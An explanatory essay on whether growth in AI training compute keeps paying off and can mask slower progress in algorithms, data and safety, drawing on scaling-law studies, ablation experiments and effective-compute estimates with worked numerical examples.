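# Does scaling AI compute keep working, and can it hide weak progress on efficiency and safety?

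## What is being asked, and how growth can hide a weakness

An AI system's performance depends on how much computing power its developer puts into it and how well the developer uses that power. The amount of computation used to train the leading language models has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Over the same years, researchers found better model designs and training data, so the same amount of computation achieved more. The systems improved quickly, and outsiders find it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from spending on computing power and how much from research.

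### The basic terms

Developers measure computing power, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 2.7 by 1.3. They use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into making a model. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a huge amount of text, and in later reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as publicly known, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inference compute goes into producing a trained model's answers, such as a chatbot reply. Experiment compute goes into trial runs other than the final training run, as when a team trains twenty small models to choose the design of a large one.

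Experiments and other preparatory work cost far more than most descriptions of AI training suggest. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed, because chips sit idle more often during them. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

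Developers also need a measure of whether a model is getting better. In pretraining that measure is the loss, which rises as the model gives the actual next word a lower probability. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Some loss always remains, because several words could reasonably come next in most sentences. The part that more compute can remove is called the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss, or another score, as a function of compute, model size or data.

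Software progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, through better algorithms or data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than the older GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although both took about the same training compute. Algorithmic progress is the part that comes from algorithms alone, such as the switch from LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Ho thinks it is a misnomer to call all software progress "algorithmic", as many writers do, because better data may account for most of it.

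Researchers measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function *f*(*C*), because it can differ between small and large training runs. If the old method reaches some performance with compute *C*, the new one reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*). By Ho's account of their experiments, a modern Transformer had a gain of 6.3 over an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP.

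Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result each year, effective compute doubles each year even on unchanged hardware, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They warned that the 25-fold figure might not be representative of AI as a whole, and they were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

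### Three separate questions

Does more compute still bring gains? Could a developer cut back on research into algorithms and data and make up the difference with more compute? And can the gains from compute hide a weakness elsewhere?

People often treat whether scaling keeps working and whether it can hide weak progress as one question, but the answers can differ. More compute might reliably improve models and still be far too expensive a substitute for a good idea. It can also hide a slowdown in research only while it keeps improving models. If it stopped doing so, the slowdown would show up in the results at once.

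### What masking means

Masking happens when improvement in a total hides the weakening of one of its components. It can take three forms in AI development.

Growth in compute can hide slower software progress. Models keep improving at the usual rate, but more of the improvement comes from larger training runs and less from better methods.

Growth in capability can hide a lack of safety-specific progress, meaning improvement in a safety property beyond what greater general capability brings. Suppose a new model refuses more dangerous requests than the previous one only because it interprets requests more accurately. Its safety score goes up, although its developer has learned nothing new about making models safe. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the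 industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. A safety score that rises only because capability does doesn't show whether those measures are catching up.

A company's growth can hide organisational faults. Revenue and headcount may climb while code review gets careless, or while nobody is sure who has the authority to stop a release. A company that loses track of its old experiments can pay to run them again as long as it has plenty of money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to three-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, at least half of the staff at any time have been there for less than a year, and few of them can remember how things worked before.

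Exact calculation is possible only for compute and software, because effective compute is defined as their product. For safety, researchers have to estimate how much capability contributed. Organisational faults have no common unit of measurement, so the evidence about them is mostly individual cases.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer increases its training compute five-fold and its software efficiency three-fold each year, so its effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. Both rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI puts the trend in training compute at five-fold a year, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of a little under three-fold a year.

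Now research slows down, and software efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year. In the same year, the developer raises a lot of money and speeds up its compute growth to ten-fold. Effective compute still grows 15-fold (10 × 1.5), so any benchmark score that depends only on effective compute stays on its trend line.

Faster software progress can also hide a slowdown in compute growth. If compute growth drops to 2.5-fold while software progress speeds up to six-fold, the total is again 15-fold.

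| Invented case | Compute, per year | Software, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to the next 15-fold gain if compute stops growing | Time to the next 15-fold gain if software stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Research slows, compute speeds up | 10× | 1.5× | 15× | 6.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Compute slows, research speeds up | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

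The cases look identical until one input stops growing. If compute stops growing at the starting point, effective compute still triples each year, for a nine-fold gain over two years. If compute stops growing after research has slowed, effective compute grows only 2.25-fold over two years, and the developer needs almost seven years to match what it used to gain in one.

Ten-fold compute growth is also much harder to sustain. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, if training runs stay the same length, five-fold growth in compute requires multiplying spending by about 3.4 each year, and ten-fold growth requires multiplying it by 6.7. A few companies also can't outgrow the chip industry indefinitely. Epoch AI argues that the top developers have so far expanded faster than the world's total stock of AI compute,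 and that within a few years they may hold so much of it that their growth depends on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. A developer limited to that pace would increase its effective compute 7.5-fold a year with healthy research and 3.75-fold with slower research.

The table is based on the generous assumption that software progress continues at the same speed after compute stops growing. Progress might slow, because researchers need compute for experiments that show which ideas work, and some improvements reach their full benefit only in larger training runs. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, which they have little reason to do now. Nobody has tried holding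 compute fixed at a leading company, so the 2.5 and 6.7 years are better read as illustrations of the gap than as forecasts.

### What evidence would reveal it

One way to detect masking is to measure the components separately, but researchers can seldom observe algorithmic progress directly. They usually take the rise in capability, subtract the part that extra compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual in economics, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

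Any error in the other numbers carries over into the residual. In the example of the developer whose research has slowed, an outsider may not know that compute growth has risen from five-fold to ten-fold a year. That outsider will divide 15 by 5 and conclude that software is still improving three-fold a year, so the estimate will hide the slowdown too. Outsiders could easily make this mistake, because public data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Even with perfect compute figures, the estimate would be imprecise. Ho lists a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year for the three-fold estimate of 2024, which is too wide to reliably distinguish the healthy developer in the example from the one whose research had slowed.

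Developers could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI systems produced. They found no public data on how much inference compute goes into research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, a closer look than most outsiders get. According to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores on an index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If growth in capabilities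 sped up and growth in training compute did not, software progress must have sped up, which is evidence against a hidden research slowdown at this one company.

That conclusion is tentative for several reasons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. The article also gives METR's wider range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with a lot of uncertainty. Running those AI systems takes inference compute, so some of what looks like software progress may be compute that the company used elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check the components because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment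 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The other way to detect masking is to look at a period when one input stops growing. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the most likely explanation. This is consistent with the five-fold annual trend, because one flat year barely changes a line fitted over six years. If software progress had already faded, capabilities should have levelled off during that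 year. The test is imperfect because companies may still have been increasing the compute they used for experiments and inference.

The equivalent test for safety is to compare models of similar general capability from different years, or to change the safety method while keeping the model fixed. Organisational faults are more likely to show up in incident investigations and internal records, or when revenue and hiring stall and the company no longer has the money or staff to work around them.

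## Training experiments on the returns to compute

Researchers can test whether more compute still improves models by training a family of models that differ only in scale, with the same design, data and training method. Nobody can hold these factors fixed when comparing the models that companies release. But hardly anyone can afford to repeat a frontier training run as an experiment, so conclusions about the largest models are mostly extrapolated from smaller ones.

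### How a scaling experiment works

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In one part of the study, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, so at a fixed budget a larger model sees less text. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models could not represent enough of the patterns in language and larger ones had seen too little text.

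The next step is to fit a curve through the best results. The usual formula is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute, *E* the irreducible loss and *A* a constant that sets the overall level. The exponent *α* gives the rate of return. Subtracting *E* leaves the reducible loss, which falls along a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Nobody can observe *E* directly, so researchers estimate it along with the rest of the curve, and it differs from one collection of text to another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 1.9 and cites other fits from 1.68 to 2.01.

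Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted their curves without *E* in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.050, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten, because loss on real text cannot reach zero. Their exponent describes the whole loss, so it is not comparable with exponents for the reducible part. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared published studies and found that nearly all of them get an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit the curve as Kaplan and colleagues did.

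The two teams disagreed about how to use additional compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, which was an efficiency gain because the compute was unchanged.

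### What the exponent means

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19% (10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81), and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an exponent of 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. If training compute keeps growing five-fold a year, compute alone would halve the reducible loss in 4.6 years at the lower exponent and 2.8 years at the higher one. The two studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, and the lower exponent comes from models with at most 29 million parameters.

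Returns to compute can diminish even when a scaling law holds exactly. The table uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, including an irreducible loss of 1.69. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the actual next token |
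|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10^19 | 1.00 | 2.69 | 7% |
| 4.9 × 10^21 | 0.50 | 2.19 | 11% |
| 4.4 × 10^23 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 4.0 × 10^25 | 0.125 | 1.82 | 16% |

Every row lies exactly on the curve. Each step down the table multiplies the compute by about 90 and removes half as much loss as the step before. Even with unlimited compute, the probability would not rise above about 18%. An investor who learns that "scaling laws still hold" can therefore predict the next gain, but still doesn't know whether it is worth the price. If the scaling laws broke down, the loss would stop following the curve.

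The curve has predicted some larger runs well. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* recounts that OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted a law to runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run. The model's loss was slightly lower than forecast. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the fixed-budget method and again found approximate power laws for standard language models.

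Predictions from scaling laws depend heavily on how the curve is fitted. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a straight-line extrapolation with no floor missed the loss of a larger model by 0.47, more than the difference between the second and third rows of the table. A formula with a floor missed by about a quarter as much. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' fit and disputed their reported confidence intervals. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found scaling laws even in models with a few million parameters, if researchers tune the training settings rigorously, but urged care in extrapolating from them. There is also no accepted explanation of why language-model loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out, so nobody can say in advance where the pattern should end.

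### Small gains in accuracy, longer tasks

Users want a model to finish a job, and few care about its loss. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements at each step can greatly increase the length of the jobs a model can finish.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *t* steps is *p^t*. The task length at which it succeeds with probability *s* is therefore

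$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* set at one half, a model that is 99% accurate per step can manage about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage about 138, and at 99.9% about 693. Between 99% and 99.9%, a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the model can manage tasks about ten times as long.

Longer tasks can still require much more compute. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, that doubling would take 90 times the compute at one of the exponents above and 1,700 times at the other. Errors may fall faster, since a step in a practical task differs from predicting a token. Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not measure how step accuracy depends on training compute. They chose not to fit a scaling law because they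 had no more than four sizes in each family.

The researchers tested whether steps are independent. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up in turn. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, and larger models stayed accurate for longer. Yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

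Accuracy fell as the task went on, and the researchers separated two causes by editing the record of earlier answers. The first was input length, since accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost entirely avoided this decline over 100 turns. The second was errors in the record. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less susceptible. Inserted errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering.

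If a model's accuracy falls even before it has made a mistake, its first mistake tends to come sooner. If accuracy starts at 99% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point each turn, the chance of a perfect record falls below half at turn 29, compared with turn 69 if accuracy stays constant. Mistakes that make later mistakes more likely don't affect when the first one occurs, but they make recovery harder in jobs where one mistake isn't fatal. The formula also leaves out self-correction, which would lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their artificial task as necessary but not sufficient for long practical work, because practical steps differ in difficulty and allow many possible actions.

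### Reinforcement learning

The curves so far describe pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report the largest published experiment on reinforcement learning, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers and measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection.

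The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* (not the same *A* as in the pretraining formula) is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, the researchers' preferred recipe had a *B* of about 2. At that value, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice *C*_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, so further doublings add almost nothing.

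In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000. The results followed the forecast closely. The fitted curve for their recipe levelled off at a pass rate of 61%, and three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about two percentage points.

That ceiling applies only to one model, training set and method. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, although they slowed early progress. Several other changes to the method mainly affected how quickly a model reached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who tests only in short runs can choose the wrong method.

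A change in numerical precision provides the most direct evidence on whether compute can replace research. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curves, the old method could not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. But the benefit depended on the rest of the recipe. With all the other improvements in place, removing the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model but still hurt the larger one.

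Studies from 2026 show that a ceiling is hard to see in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted its data almost perfectly. In maths, its forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains that the two shapes are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, and only a long run reveals where it bends. A developer in that middle stretch can see steady gains without knowing how close the ceiling is. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found more regularity in the training choices, with the best model size, batch size and learning rate all following power laws in compute. None of this yet amounts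 to the long-range forecasting achieved in pretraining, because a two-fold increase in compute is a much easier test of a forecast than a 10,000-fold increase.

### Longer inference

Experiments on inference compute keep the trained model fixed and let it write more reasoning before it answers. This greatly improved results on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than a few numbers in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add over 100. GPT-5, the best of the models tested in 2025, reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy.

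Extra reasoning helps far less when a model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its higher settings, but its accuracy hardly changed. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than six percentage points on one test when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because at 256 they often ran out of tokens before finishing.

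Gains also shrink on reasoning tasks. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that additional tokens helped less at higher token budgets, and that models sometimes abandoned a correct answer as they kept reasoning. The best reasoning length varied with the problem's difficulty. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) similarly describes accuracy rising with length, then falling as the output becomes repetitive.

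Averages can hide large gains on particular problems. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 questions in a 2025 mathematics competition, using a method that allowed up to 128,000 tokens of reasoning. The model reliably solved several questions that it had rarely solved with shorter reasoning, but did not improve on others. Part of the gain may come from the method rather than the longer reasoning, because the comparison model used a different method.

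### When text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law assumes that every token of training text is new. In full, it is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.25, of which 0.08 comes from the limited size of the model and 0.16 from the limited amount of text. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would keep the 0.16.

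Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that compute for pretraining quadruples each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. To simulate a future with plenty of compute and little text, they limited their models to 200 million tokens of training text. Repeating the text several times helped at first, but after too many passes the models began to memorise it, and their loss on new text rose. Increasing model size led to the same problem, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

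Better training methods restored some of the return. Kim and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times the usual setting, and loss again fell steadily with model size. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of methods, even with unlimited compute. When compute grows four-fold a year and developers split the increase equally between model size and text, they need twice as much text each year. If the 5.17-fold saving carried over to frontier models, it would cover only about two and a half years of that growth.

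*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from repeating text by training hundreds of models, with up to 16 passes over the same text. Each additional pass did more harm than the last, and the harm was greater for larger models and smaller collections of text. Under a 2023 formula, repeated text could become worthless but never harmful.

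They then trained the models that each formula recommended, using 500 million tokens of text. With the original Chinchilla formula, doubling the compute from 1 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP made the model worse, because the extra compute went into a larger model and ten passes over the text instead of eight. The loss rose from about 2.94 to 3.02. With their own formula, they trained a much larger model for only three passes, and the loss fell from 2.92 to 2.88. More compute still helped, but only with their formula, and these models were small by frontier standards.

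The best number of passes over the training text depends on the model and the cost of text. According to *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the common rule of thumb of allowing four passes suits models of about 3 billion parameters trained on roughly Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, and larger models should make fewer. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that as text becomes more expensive, the cheapest way to reach a given performance is to use less text and repeat it more.

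Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studies rephrased web pages and machine-written textbooks separately and varies how much natural text accompanies them, since a result for one mixture may not apply to another. Rephrasing, the approach used in *RePro* (2025), can recover pages that quality filters would have thrown away. *RePro* warns that synthetic text tends to be less varied than human writing and that indiscriminate use can cause model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output become worse at handling new material.

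## Experiments that separate better methods from more compute

The scaling experiments described so far kept the method fixed and varied the compute. To measure what better methods have contributed, experimenters have to train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. The most thorough attempt is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for an earlier statistical estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they found less than a hundredth of that gain. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes that help more as developers use more compute.

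### Removing improvements one at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older components one at a time. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

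Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalisation before each layer's calculations instead of after them. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters during training, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older SGD. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear function inside each layer) improved it 1.17-fold. Changing how the learning rate rises and falls made a difference of less than 5%.

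These gains don't multiply. The researchers also built a "Retro" Transformer with four older components at once. The modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as this version, although the product of the individual gains was 3.55. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, where the product was 21.7. This is likely because the parts of a good design suit one another, so an old part swapped in alone works badly among new ones and makes the part it replaced look more useful than it was. Multiplying published improvements will probably overestimate progress.

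The combined figures, which come from curves fitted to many runs, are also rough. Comparing individual training runs instead changes the Retro Transformer's figure from 1.33 to 2.7 and the LSTM's from 7.9 to 5.9.

The team could not test every change in such small models, so it took some estimates from the literature: two-fold for mixture-of-experts (a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks), three-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

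### A gap that widens with compute

The ablations compared methods at one small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each design. They fitted a power law to the reducible loss of the best runs above 10^16 FLOP.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, so its curve runs almost parallel to the modern Transformer's. The improvements since 2017 therefore reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale in the experiment.

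A few lines of algebra show why different exponents make the gain grow. Let the reducible loss be $A_{\text{old}}C^{-a}$ for the old method with compute *C*, and $A_{\text{new}}K^{-b}$ for the new method with compute *K*. The two methods perform equally well when

$$K = \left(\frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/b} C^{a/b}$$

The compute-equivalent gain is *C*/*K*, so

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

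If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with *C* as long as both power laws hold.

Suppose *a*/*b* is 0.75 and the gain is four-fold at 10^18 FLOP. The gain then grows as *C*^0.25, so it increases ten-fold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

| Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Gain | Compute the new method needs (FLOP) |
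|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 4× | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| 10^20 | 13× | 7.9 × 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 40× | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| 10^24 | 126× | 7.9 × 10^21 |
| 10^26 | 400× | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The new method is the same in the first and last rows. Its gain is 100 times larger in the last row only because the training runs are larger.

How fast the gain grows depends on which method's compute one counts. From top to bottom, the old method's compute grows 100-million-fold while the new method's grows only a million-fold, so the gain grows faster when measured by the new method's compute. It grows as that compute raised to the power *b*/*a* − 1, which is one third here. This exponent is the relevant one for a developer who has already switched to the new method. If the developer's training compute grows five-fold a year, its gain over the old method grows about 1.7-fold a year (5^(1/3)) without any further research.

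### From small runs to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching from an LSTM to a Transformer of the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended gives a 352-fold gain. Rebalancing model size and training text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised gives a further 3.7-fold gain. Everything else gives a further 2.6-fold gain, mostly from the assumed two-fold gain for mixture-of-experts. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

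Because the gains multiply, the researchers use logarithms to divide the credit among them. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain, and the move to the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better tokenizers, improvements outside the study or errors in the exponents might explain the difference.

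The team calculated the gain from rebalancing and did not test it experimentally. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan and colleagues' older advice. The two recommendations give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP and diverge at larger scales. It is often unclear which one a developer followed. Later studies traced part of Kaplan and colleagues' mistake to the small size of their models, which is a reason to be cautious about an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters.

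Earlier versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave larger total efficiency gains, which commentators still quote. Its conference abstract gives a 6,930-fold gain by 2023, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the earlier figures to compare a 21,400-fold gain under the actual growth of compute with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed at that level, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. In the current version of the paper, the gain is also smaller at low compute. At 10^16 FLOP, it may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would bring.

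### Progress compared with what?

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it makes no annual progress when compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

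Both figures describe the same models. The first correctly shows that an LSTM would fall further behind each year, even though researchers in this example found no improvements after the first model. A graph of efficiency against an old baseline can keep rising for as long as compute does, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers are finding new improvements every year.

The figure of zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives the same two-fold gain at every scale. But Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and concluded in *Towards Greater Leverage* that the advantage over dense models grows with compute as a power law. For one design, they predicted a more than seven-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters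 for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens of text. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

If that result holds generally, the hypothetical series would show progress even against dense Transformers, but the progress would still come from larger training runs. The scale-dependent share of past gains would also be higher than 88%. Forethought cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Estimates therefore range from two-fold to 20-fold, which leaves this one design's contribution uncertain.

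### Weak points in the extrapolation

The totals for 2023 depend heavily on a small difference between two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues made that difference 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves matched to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. When they changed the exponents without keeping that match, the range was 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first test is fairer because the second includes curves that don't fit the team's measurements. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

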